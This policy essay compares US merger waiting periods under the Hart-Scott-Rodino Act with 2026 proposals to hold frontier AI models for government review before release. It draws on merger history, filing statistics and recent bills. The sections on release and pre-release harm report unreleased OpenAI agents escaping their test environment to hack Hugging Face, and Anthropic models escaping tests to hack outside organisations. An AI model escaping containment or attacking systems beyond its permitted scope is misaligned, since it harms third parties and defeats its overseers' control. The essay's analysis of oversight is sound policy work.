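# Merger waiting periods under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act as a model for holds on AI releases

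## What merger waiting periods and AI release holds are

A merger brings two companies under common ownership, usually because one buys the other. Most mergers matter to few people besides the owners and staff. But when the two companies compete for the same customers, the merger ends that competition, and the combined company may be able to charge more or offer less without losing much business. A merger between a company and its supplier can do similar damage if the combined company refuses to sell to its rivals. For these reasons, most large economies have a law against mergers that harm competition. In the United States, it is section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforce it against mergers. Merger lawyers usually call them "the agencies".

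The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) set the timetable for their work. Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify both agencies and then wait, usually for thirty days, before closing (legally completing) the deal. In most cases the agencies find nothing to pursue, and the companies close once the waiting period ends. If one of the agencies wants to know more, it issues a second request, a demand for further documents and data. The companies then cannot lawfully close until they have substantially complied and a further period, usually another thirty days, has passed. After that they may close unless a judge stops them. An agency that still objects has to go to court, normally to ask for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the deal until the court decides the case against it. The Act gives the agencies notice of a merger and time to review it, but no power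 to approve or forbid it themselves.

The European Union has a stronger system. Its executive body, the European Commission, reviews large mergers in one or two timed phases and can forbid a deal itself, so companies that object must appeal.

A rule that imposes a waiting period has to specify what starts the period, how long it lasts, what can extend it, and what the parties may do when it ends. The merger rules on these points have developed over half a century. The main American proposals to make AI developers wait date from 2026, and they settle only some of these points.

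### Executive Order 14409

A release hold is a period during which a developer may not, or agrees not to, release an AI model while a government examines it. Holds are meant for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most proposals for holds stem from the fear that such a model could help someone break into computer systems or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

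As of early December 2026, no federal statute imposes a release hold in the United States, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order concerns "covered frontier models", a category that depends on how well a model performs in cyber operations. It gave a group of federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), sixty days to build a classified testing process, decide the threshold at which a model counts as covered, and design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

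The access lasts "up to 30 days", so a developer that offers a week is within the terms. The period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which happens before general release, although press accounts often describe the period as the thirty days before the public gets the model. The order does not require a developer to hold a model back if the examiners dislike what they find. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore provides for early access, which works as a release hold only to the extent that a developer agrees to wait.

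The White House had considered a longer period. In May 2026 ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* described leaked accounts of a draft that would have given the government access ninety days before public launch, and relayed a CNN report that some of the companies in the talks wanted fourteen. On the other side, a group of Republican politicians had written to Trump to ask for government approval of potentially dangerous systems. The signed order set the period at thirty days without giving a reason for the number. The first waiting period under the HSR Act is also thirty days, but nothing in the order connects the two. The drop from ninety to thirty somewhat overstates the change, because the draft's ninety days ran to public launch and the order's thirty run to release to the trusted partners. If a developer keeps a model with its partners for some weeks before launch,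 the government gets access more than thirty days before the public does.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how the framework works in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for the framework and notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". It also says a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the agencies draw the criteria narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. Three days after the deadline, the Office of Senator Warner announced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) that five Democratic senators had written to the administration for answers, and complained that "basic questions" surrounded the order's implementation. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot learn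 from the published order which models are covered or what result would worry the examiners.

The administration has meanwhile held models back by other means. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department directed the developer Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to the senators' letter, published as the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Eighteen days of private negotiation followed. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the department withdrew the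 controls entirely at the end of the month but reserved "the right to reevaluate". The same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

Section 3(c) did not prevent any of this, because it limits only what that section of the order authorizes. The Anthropic episode was a suspension of models already in use, so it was not strictly a release hold. The request to OpenAI came closer to one. Both show how the government acts when it is worried about a model and has no timetable to follow. A merging company knows on the day it files when it may close the deal if nobody objects, whereas Anthropic had no such date on 12 June.

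### The proposed clocks

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed two mandatory waiting periods for AI releases. In July 2026 he introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026 (S.5061). According to the law firm King & Spalding, the bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered frontier model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. The developer would not need approval or have to fix anything the NSA found. By September Warner had moved to a second proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release.

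On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the second bill by unanimous consent, a procedure in which a bill passes without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked the bill. Because a single objection is enough, the episode shows little about how many senators would vote for a 45-day rule. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state AI laws. The article reports no objection from him to the 45 days themselves.

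A House bill, the American AI Security Act, has a fuller timetable. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced it on 18 September. New Jersey 101.5, a local broadcaster, reported it as introduced that day in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, but the trade publication MeriTalk dates the formal introduction to 10 November, with the Republican Mike Lawler as co-sponsor. Developers would have to give the NSA the model itself and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans before a first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with one possible 30-day extension. Deployment would then generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but the developer could deploy anyway if the government didn't finish the review in time.

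OpenAI published its own proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the order. It would have Congress require evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests some models by agreement with their developers, would do the evaluations. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI had the staff and equipment for them. CAISI could make recommendations but would have no power "to approve or block deployments", and the developer would publish the findings and its response to them. The proposal includes a "defined statutory timeline" but doesn't specify a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

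| Rule or proposal | Length | Reviewer | Extension | When time runs out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSR Act (in force, mandatory) | Usually 30 days from filing | FTC or Justice Department | Second request: until substantial compliance, then usually 30 days | Companies may close; the agency may still sue | The statute |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies | None | Developer remains free to release | Federal Register |
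| Secure AI Development Act (bill) | At least 21 days before the model enters commerce | NSA | None reported | Release without approval | King & Spalding |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (bill) | At least 45 days before release | AI Safety Board, Commerce Department | None reported | No rule reported | Roll Call |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | 30 days | NSA | One, of 30 days | Release if the review is unfinished; otherwise release depends on carrying out recommendations | MeriTalk |
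| OpenAI's blueprint (proposal) | Set by statute, no number given | CAISI | None | Release without penalty | OpenAI |

Warner's two periods count backward from release, so the developer picks a release date and must hand over the model the required number of days earlier. The HSR waiting period counts forward from a filing, and a filing with serious omissions does not start it. A backward count needs a similar rule, or a developer could hand over a half-finished model 45 days ahead and keep changing it until launch.

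The American AI Security Act is the closest to the HSR Act in outline, with a thirty-day review, a single extension and release by default. But if the NSA finishes on time and makes recommendations, the developer would have to follow them before deploying, as MeriTalk describes the bill, whereas an agency that objects to a merger has to persuade a judge to block it. The review is therefore limited to sixty days, but the hold could last for as long as the developer needed to make the changes.

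### Missed deadlines

Release by default is the most disputed feature of these clocks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology markup of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that the evaluator may lack the capacity to finish in time. An evaluator that cannot block a release can influence it only through its findings, and it has none if time runs out. The duty therefore constrains developers least when the evaluator is busiest, which may well be when several companies are releasing powerful models at once. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects a shortage of expert staff, whom AI companies can pay more, to be a bigger problem than computing power. She proposes giving the evaluator a time-limited extension when it misses a deadline, instead of letting the release proceed automatically.

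There is also a case for OpenAI's rule. Without a binding deadline, an understaffed office could keep a model off the market indefinitely just by failing to finish its review, without anyone having to show that the model was dangerous. Khan accepts part of this argument. She says that keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and release is a legitimate value.

The HSR Act has the same default, and the companies may close their deal if the agencies do nothing. This is tolerable in merger review because an agency that is short of time can prolong the wait with a second request, and it can sue even after the deal has closed. OpenAI's blueprint gives the evaluator no comparable way to prolong the wait. As for later suits, it would preserve liability for severe harms, but Khan observes that liability after a catastrophe does not undo it. The extension she proposes would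 bring the AI waiting period closer to merger practice, though she does not draw the comparison. A fixed extension would also be easier to predict than a second request, whose length depends largely on how fast the companies answer.

### What counts as release

Merger law delays a single event, the closing. It happens on a known date that the companies' lawyers can prove, and most of the harm the law is concerned with can only come afterwards. The AI proposals measure their waiting periods to different events. The executive order uses release to trusted partners, S.5061 uses introduction into commerce, and OpenAI's blueprint uses public release. Gottheimer's bill covers first release and substantial modifications. These events can be weeks apart for the same model, so a thirty-day rule and a forty-five-day rule may differ by more or less than fifteen days. Modified versions add a problem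 that merger review mostly avoids, because developers update their models often and someone has to decide which updates are big enough to start a new waiting period. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for "clear thresholds" on this and leaves policymakers to set them.

Models can also cause harm before release by any of these definitions. In July 2026 OpenAI models, some of them unreleased, broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. A hold on release of any length would not have prevented the attack, because the models were still being tested. OpenAI's blueprint covers powerful models in internal use separately, through periodic assessments by outside organizations. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict internal use by emergency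 order.

### The Congress of 2027

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills lapse with it. Gottheimer's bill was introduced less than eight weeks before that date, so its sponsors will probably have to start again, as will Warner. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the midterm elections gave the Democrats majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Warner may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. But Trump remains president, and on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump signed a statement with AI executives at the White House that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The law firm Crowell & Moring,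 in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for frontier-model legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

Legislation may not include a waiting period. The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 bipartisan co-sponsors, sets no fixed waiting period, according to Crowell & Moring. It relies on safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports, and its emergency orders require a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without her Republican co-author. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that included a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic has been lobbying for a bill under which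 the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt one. A law could combine a power to stop particular models with a rule that every covered model must wait, as merger law does for deals. Without the waiting rule, the government would need another way to learn of a dangerous model in time to stop it.

People in this debate have mostly looked for precedents outside merger law. The Congressional Research Service likened the order's treatment of AI to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Khan describes Anthropic's June 2026 framework as following the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests and certifies aircraft. No published proposal appears to take the HSR Act as its model, so the comparison with merger review is original analysis, without the authority of a proposal's drafter. Certification suits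 a regulator that knows in advance what a safe product looks like, but Khan notes that accepted measurements do not yet exist for some of the gravest AI risks, including loss of control. Merger review is worth comparing because it works without such a standard. The agencies have a limited time to examine each deal on its own facts, and must then act or let it proceed.

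## Why Congress made merging companies wait

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibited anticompetitive mergers long before 1976, but companies did not have to tell the government before merging. According to *Hart-Scott-Rodino Premerger Program Improvements* (1995), a paper on later changes to the program, the antitrust agencies often did not know about a deal until it had closed. If they heard of it in time, they could ask a court to stop it. Otherwise they had to sue afterwards and, if they won, ask for divestiture, a court order that makes the buyer sell or spin off what it bought.

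Divestiture is often hard. A company that buys a rival usually closes duplicate plants, combines the two sales forces and moves customers onto its own contracts, and some of the rival's managers leave. Years later a judge can order the sale of a factory, but the order will not bring back the managers and customers who made the rival a serious competitor. Delay also helped the buyer, which kept the merger's profits while the case went on and became harder to break up each year.

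### The El Paso case

In the House debate on the 1976 bill, the supporters' main example was a merger of gas pipelines. In 1957 El Paso Natural Gas, which owned nearly 8,000 miles of pipeline, decided to merge with Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which owned 1,500. Time's *Oil & Gas* reported that El Paso had bought 99.8% of the smaller company's stock but was still running the two separately when the Justice Department sued, claiming that the merger would reduce competition to supply the West Coast. The department filed its suit on 22 July 1957. On 7 August, according to the Supreme Court opinion published by Leagle, El Paso asked the Federal Power Commission, which regulated pipelines, for permission to combine the assets. Time considered the commission more sympathetic to pipeline companies than the antitrust authorities were. The commission's *Order Issuing Certificates of Public Convenience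 and Necessity Authorizing Merger with Conditions* gave permission on 23 December 1959, and the companies merged while the antitrust suit was still undecided.

In 1962 the Supreme Court held that the commission should have waited for the antitrust case. Two years later it ruled that the acquisition was illegal and told the trial court to order divestiture without delay. The parties then settled, but the Supreme Court rejected the settlement in 1967 because it wanted a complete divestiture. A federal court in Utah issued another decree in 1968, and the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1969. On 16 June 1972, fifteen years after the government had sued, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado entered the decree that separated the companies, in *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (1972).

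Although the pipe stays in place, separating a pipeline company is complicated because the company also needs gas to sell. *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* describes the plan El Paso proposed to the Utah court, under which a "New Company" would receive the pipeline property, $5 million in working capital and designated gas reserves. The reserves remained an issue, and the Colorado court's 1971 plan included its own allocation of them. In December 1974, El Paso and the separated pipeline company asked the court to change its 1972 decree so that El Paso could keep its shares in a gas production company, according to the court's order in *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (1975).

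Peter Rodino, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, told the House on 2 August 1976 that the El Paso case had taken 17 years and gone to the Supreme Court six times (*Antitrust Premerger Notification Act*, Congressional Record, 1976). He said the company had made illegal profits of $24,000 a day, or nearly $9 million a year, which it never had to give up, and had sent thirty lawyers against the government's one. A lawyer who worked on the case for the government told the Senate that the divestiture eventually succeeded, but that the western gas industry had stayed uncompetitive for a decade after the Supreme Court declared the merger unlawful.

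El Paso is a slightly odd argument for a notification law, because the Justice Department knew of the deal early enough to sue while the companies were still operating separately. But nothing kept them separate while the case went on. A waiting period solves that problem only if the government uses the time to prepare a request for a preliminary injunction and a court hears it quickly. To speed up the hearing, the House bill required courts to assign a judge to any such request immediately and to put it ahead of most other business.

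### Elzinga's study of divestitures

El Paso was an extreme case, but divestiture had a poor record in less famous cases too. In *The Antimerger Law: Pyrrhic Victories?* (1969), the economist Kenneth Elzinga examined 39 merger cases in which the government had obtained some relief. Because the government could win in court and still fail to restore competition, he judged each remedy by whether it had re-created an independent company able to compete.

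In the thesis on which the article drew, Elzinga rated the relief successful in 6 cases, sufficient in 4, deficient in 8 and unsuccessful in 21. Only 10 of the 39 remedies, about a quarter, were adequate. These ratings did not account for how long the relief took. When he added a standard for time, more than three-quarters of the cases fell into the lowest category.

The sample is small and the ratings depend on one economist's judgment, so the exact share is only a rough estimate. Still, he would have had to misjudge at least ten of the 29 failures for half of the remedies to count as adequate. The study shows that Congress had evidence from more than one bad case when it decided that suing after a merger was not enough. Because it is a study of divestitures, it cannot show how much better the government would have done by going to court before closing.

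### The debate of 1976

Rodino told the House that separating merged companies was "like trying to unscramble an omelet". He proposed giving the agencies notice of large mergers early enough to judge them before the companies mixed their assets. Edward Hutchinson, the senior Republican on the committee, agreed. He said an injunction was the best and sometimes the only remedy for an illegal merger, but the government could not get one in time without knowing about the merger in advance. Supporters stressed that the bill changed only procedure, not which mergers were illegal.

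President Eisenhower had asked Congress for premerger notification five years in a row, and in the 1950s the House unanimously passed a bill similar to the 1976 act. The act covered deals above a minimum size in which one company was worth at least $100 million and the other at least $10 million. Rodino expected it to cover about 150 of the largest mergers each year, "the ones that are the most difficult to 'unscramble.'" The basic wait was thirty days, and the agencies could add up to twenty days after receiving any further information they requested.

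Charles Wiggins, a California Republican, thought it unfair that the government could see a deal, raise no objection and sue after the companies had relied on its silence. William Hughes, the New Jersey Democrat who managed the bill, replied that it might be very difficult, or even impossible, for the Justice Department to judge within thirty days whether a merger was illegal and collect the proof to win a case. The bill kept the government's right to sue later, as the Act still does.

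The strongest objections in the record are to an early Senate draft, which would have required courts to block a challenged merger automatically unless the companies proved that the government had no case or that the delay would do irreparable damage. The government could then have stopped many mergers without first persuading a judge that they were illegal. Hutchinson called this reversal of the burden of proof a radical departure from American legal principles. According to a White House paper in the Ford Library's *Congressional* files, the Senate dropped the automatic injunction after strong opposition from the administration and others.

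Hutchinson also complained that the Senate's text let the agencies extend the wait indefinitely by sending a new request for information each time the last one was answered. He said the text lacked a proper test of size, so if one department store sold a delivery truck to another, they would have to notify the government as though they were merging. He also worried about cash tender offers. In these, a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders, and a delay can defeat the bid by giving the company's management time to resist. The House bill gave these offers a shorter wait of 21 days.

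John Ashbrook, an Ohio Republican, said he had heard that the bill could affect 18,000 family-owned businesses and make them harder to sell when the owners died or retired. Hughes replied that the thresholds would have covered only 59 mergers in 1972. The numbers differ in part because a business can be large enough for the law to cover without anyone trying to buy it. Hughes had the stronger argument about who would have to file in a given year, but the coverage grew. The final Act set a lower threshold for the size of the stake than the House bill, and in 1979 Latimer, in *Premerger Notification*, complained of "runaway regulation" that took up 100 pages of small print and covered hundreds of deals a year.

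The House accepted the final text by 242 votes to 138 on 16 September 1976, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 1180* (1976). The vote is a poor measure of support for the waiting period, because the same bill let state attorneys general sue for antitrust damages, a provision President Ford had opposed. The White House paper found "little controversy" over premerger notification. The new law took effect after a delay. The day after enactment, Lipton (1976), a New York merger lawyer, told his clients that they had 150 days, enough for most deals, and that "now is the time to act". An AI release hold with a similar grace period would give developers a reason to release early, perhaps before they had finished their own safety tests.

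### Open weights and hosted models

The unscrambling argument applies much more strongly to AI models whose developers publish the weights, which are the numbers produced by training, than to others. Anyone can download published weights and, with enough computing power, run the model. A government can order the developer to take the file down, but it cannot recover the copies, many of which will be in other countries. Users can also modify their copies, for example to remove safeguards. Undoing the El Paso merger took about seventeen years, and undoing a release of weights may be impossible.

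Most of the leading American developers instead keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use the models over the internet. They can withdraw such a model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. This weakens the 1976 argument for a compulsory wait, because the government could allow the release and order a withdrawal if the model proved dangerous. The case for holding back a hosted model must therefore depend on the damage it could do while it is available. For example, someone who used it to find a flaw in a hospital's software would still know about the flaw after the model was withdrawn.

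The framework under Executive Order 14409 reportedly exempts open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) cites an August 2026 Axios report, based on three people connected to the order, that open-source models would not face review. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) says the voluntary tests are meant for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, probably those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies at a White House meeting on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt too. These accounts agree, but they come from unnamed people, some of whom were probably describing the same meeting. The government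 had not published the framework as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the exact terms.

If the reports are right, the framework selects models on nearly the opposite principle from the HSR Act. Rodino defended his thresholds by arguing that they picked out the mergers that were hardest to reverse. The AI framework asks for early access to models that their developers can switch off, and leaves out open models, which will stay in circulation whatever the tests find. The government can examine an open model after its release without anyone's permission, but like the antitrust agencies before 1976, it would learn of a problem too late to use the most useful remedies.

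There are still reasons for the exemption. Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit their models to a voluntary American program, and a delay that applied only to American open models could push users toward Chinese ones. The Straits Times also notes that open models have typically lagged behind the best closed ones. If they continue to lag, tests of closed models give the government some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. But the gap may not be reliable. The same article says that recent Chinese open models rival the top American products, and mentions Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, though his company sells closed models and competes with free ones.

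A rule based on reversibility would put the longest hold on publishing a model's weights. The public could still use the model during that hold, because the developer could offer it as a hosted service first and publish the weights some months later if nothing alarming had happened. Merging companies can't proceed in stages like this, because closing transfers ownership all at once.

### Harm before release

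A waiting period suits mergers because the two companies remain competitors until they close their deal. As long as they keep competing, the merger does not harm their customers. An AI model, by contrast, can act on the outside world as soon as its developer starts running it, even before release.

The intrusion into Hugging Face shows how early this can happen. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its August report that the agents responsible were being tested on their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, about a week after it happened. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also disclosed cases in which its models escaped test environments and hacked outside organizations.

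This is a problem for the review as well as for the developer. An antitrust agency can read a merger filing without affecting competition, but examiners have to run a model to test it, and some of the most useful tests involve giving it the tools to do damage. A longer hold would allow more thorough testing, but it would also create more chances for something to go wrong in a test. The examiners therefore need secure computers from the first day of the hold, which merger reviewers have never needed.

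The framework may partly do this. The Blaze, again relaying Axios, says that the government's tests take place in secure environments and that for thirty days the developer's own employees face limits on using a submitted model. If that is accurate, the framework does more than the published order suggests, because it restrains internal use as well as release. But the limits would begin only when the developer submitted the model, and by then its staff would normally have been running and testing it for some time.

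## The first thirty days after a filing

Whether a deal needs a filing depends mainly on its size. The tests are in section 7A of the Clayton Act, which was added by the HSR Act (GovInfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). The thresholds in the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) took effect on 17 February 2026. A buyer may have to file if the deal would leave it holding more than $133.9 million of the other company's shares or assets. Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies does not matter. Between the two figures, the companies must file only if one has annual sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other, roughly speaking, at least $26.8 million.

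Congress last reset the lowest threshold in 2000, at $50 million, and the FTC adjusts it every year for growth in the national economy. The threshold applies to the buyer's total holding after the deal, so a buyer cannot avoid filing by purchasing a company in small pieces. The Act exempts some acquisitions, including ordinary purchases of goods and stakes of up to 10% held solely as an investment. The filing fee ranges from $35,000 to $2.46 million, depending on the size of the deal.

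### From filing to closing

The waiting period begins when both agencies have received the completed form from both companies. A company that cannot complete the form may file what it has and explain why the rest is missing. In a tender offer only the buyer's filing starts the period, so a target that opposes the bid cannot delay the start by refusing to file. The period ends on the thirtieth day after receipt, or on the next working day if that is a weekend or public holiday. For forms received on Thursday 4 June 2026, for example, the thirtieth day is Saturday 4 July, so the period ends on Monday 6 July.

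Cash tender offers have a fifteen-day waiting period. So do sales under section 363(b) of the bankruptcy code, according to the FTC's introductory guide (2024). In these sales, a bankrupt company sells assets outside the ordinary course of business, often while it is running out of money.

Staff at both agencies read the filing, and if either agency wants to investigate, the two agree on which will do it. The investigating agency can then question the companies, their customers and their competitors. According to FTC guidance, the first waiting period ends when the agencies terminate it early, when it expires, or when the investigating agency issues a second request. How often the agencies grant early termination depends heavily on policy. They granted 265 of 911 requests in fiscal year 2025, but only eight in the previous three years combined.

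The agencies depend on honest filings, because thirty days leaves little time to discover what a company has omitted. In 2025, a company that broke the notification or waiting rules faced a penalty of up to $53,088 a day. In January of that year, the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR, alleging that it had altered documents in its filings, withheld others, and sometimes failed to file at all. The maximum penalty exceeds $650 million, and the case was still pending when the agencies last reported on it.

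Under the FTC's rules, a notification expires one year after the waiting period ends. If the buyer has not completed the purchase by then, it must file and wait again. Competition can change a lot in a year, and the limit stops a company from using an old filing for a deal that would now raise different concerns.

### How many deals draw a second request

The Justice Department (DOJ) and the FTC publish the results every year, most recently on 2 July 2026 in their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025 (MLex, *US DOJ, FTC issue Fiscal Year 2025 Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report*, 2026). Companies reported 2,006 transactions that fiscal year, and the agencies issued second requests in 41 investigations, or 2.1% of the 1,944 transactions in which they could have issued one. Over ten years the share ranged from 1.6% to 3.0%.

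| Fiscal year | Transactions reported | Second-request investigations | Share of eligible transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,832 | 54 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 2,052 | 51 | 2.6% |
| 2018 | 2,111 | 45 | 2.2% |
| 2019 | 2,089 | 61 | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% |

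In fiscal 2025, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department cleared each other to open preliminary investigations in only 9.7% of eligible transactions. The largest deals got far more attention. The agencies issued second requests for four of the 19 deals worth over $10 billion and for none of the 61 worth between $100 million and $150 million.

The number of second requests varies much less than the number of filings. Filings more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66, and in 2022 they fell to 47 although filings were still above 3,000. The additional deals may have been mostly harmless, or the agencies may have had enough staff for about fifty big investigations a year and become choosier when they were busy. An AI examiner with a fixed staff would face the same pressure to investigate a smaller share of releases as filings rose.

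### The dispute over the longer form

The Act lets the FTC require whatever information is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may be illegal. On 10 February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer form. According to Steptoe's *Update On New HSR Rule* (2025), companies had to explain the reasons for the deal, describe overlaps in their products and supply chains, and give details of officers, directors, minority investors and leading customers. Previously the agencies had asked for such material only when a filing worried them.

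The FTC estimated that the new form would take 105 hours on average, up from 37 for the old one, according to Skadden's *Federal District Court in Texas Tosses FTC’s 2025 HSR Filing Rules* (2026). American Action Forum's *District Court Strikes Down FTC's HSR Rule* reports that the FTC put the extra cost at $139.3 million in total, or $39,644 per filing. Some companies seem to have hurried to file on the old form, much as Lipton had advised his clients to hurry in 1976. Companies reported 213 transactions in February 2025 and 75 in March, compared with 139 and 123 in the same months of 2024, though a weak market may explain part of the drop.

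The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over the FTC's expanded merger filing requirements, arguing that the agency could not impose large costs on every filer for information that did comparatively little to help it choose which deals to investigate. Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the Eastern District of Texas agreed and vacated the rule on 12 February 2026 (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). He held that the FTC had not shown that the benefits would "reasonably outweigh" the costs (BenefitsPRO, *Federal court ruling vacates FTC's expanded merger filing*, 2026). The FTC had said that the form would catch illegal mergers and save staff time, but the judge found that it had substantiated neither claim (Fierce Healthcare, *Federal judge vacates FTC's expanded premerger notification requirements*).

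In its *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026), the FTC told the appeals court that no precedent required it to identify mergers it had missed before it could update an outdated form. It warned that the agencies would lack critical information in their initial reviews. On 19 March the court refused to suspend the ruling, and the old form returned to use the same day. The agencies can still request the missing material during the first waiting period through voluntary letters, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* (2026). In May the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Letter re HSR Rule Litigation* (2026) urged the FTC to continue the appeal, which was still pending at the time of the annual report. The agencies have also asked for public comments and may write a new rule whatever the court decides.

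About 98% of eligible deals receive no second request, so companies spend most of the extra hours on mergers the agencies would have let through anyway. But the judge's standard is hard for a screening agency to meet, because the agency knows least about the mergers it failed to notice.

The cost argument would be weaker for AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and a filing cost of $40,000 is tiny compared with the cost of training one of their models. But the legal risk would remain if Congress let an agency decide what was "necessary and appropriate" to demand. A statute could avoid much of that risk by listing what a developer must hand over, and Gottheimer's bill already partly does this.

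### Mergers below the threshold

A fixed threshold saves small companies the trouble of filing, but buyers can also use it to work out which deals the agencies are unlikely to notice. The economist Thomas Wollmann studied this effect in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019). Congress had raised the basic size threshold from $15 million to $50 million, effective early 2001, which exempted a large group of deals. Wollmann compared these with larger deals that still required a filing, before and after the change. He also separated mergers within an industry from mergers across industries, because a general boom in small deals would have increased both. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply.

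The study identifies competitors by industry classification, but two companies in one industry may not compete for the same customers. It also counts mergers without showing whether they did harm. Wollmann examined that question in *How to Get Away with Merger* (2020), a study of American dialysis clinics. Large chains bought many clinics in deals too small to report. He found that the FTC usually stepped in when a reportable deal would have left patients with little local choice, but hardly ever when an exempt deal would have done the same. Where exempt deals reduced competition, quality of care fell, with more hospital admissions and lower survival. Dialysis may be an unusually bad case, because patients need treatment several times a week and cannot travel far.

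The agencies may challenge a merger of any size, and the law firm HSF Kramer says they often challenge deals below the threshold. But in fiscal 2025, only two of their 18 merger enforcement actions concerned unreported deals.

### Nvidia and Groq

Even a large deal may not require a filing, depending on how it is structured. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to pay $20 billion for a licence to the technology of Groq, a smaller company whose chips run AI models after training. Many of Groq's key employees also went to Nvidia, including its chief executive and core engineering team. The price was about 150 times the lowest filing threshold, but the companies did not file. The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could still license the same technology to others, and the FTC office that runs the program has long held that such a licence is not an asset under the Act.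 Hiring people does not require a filing either.

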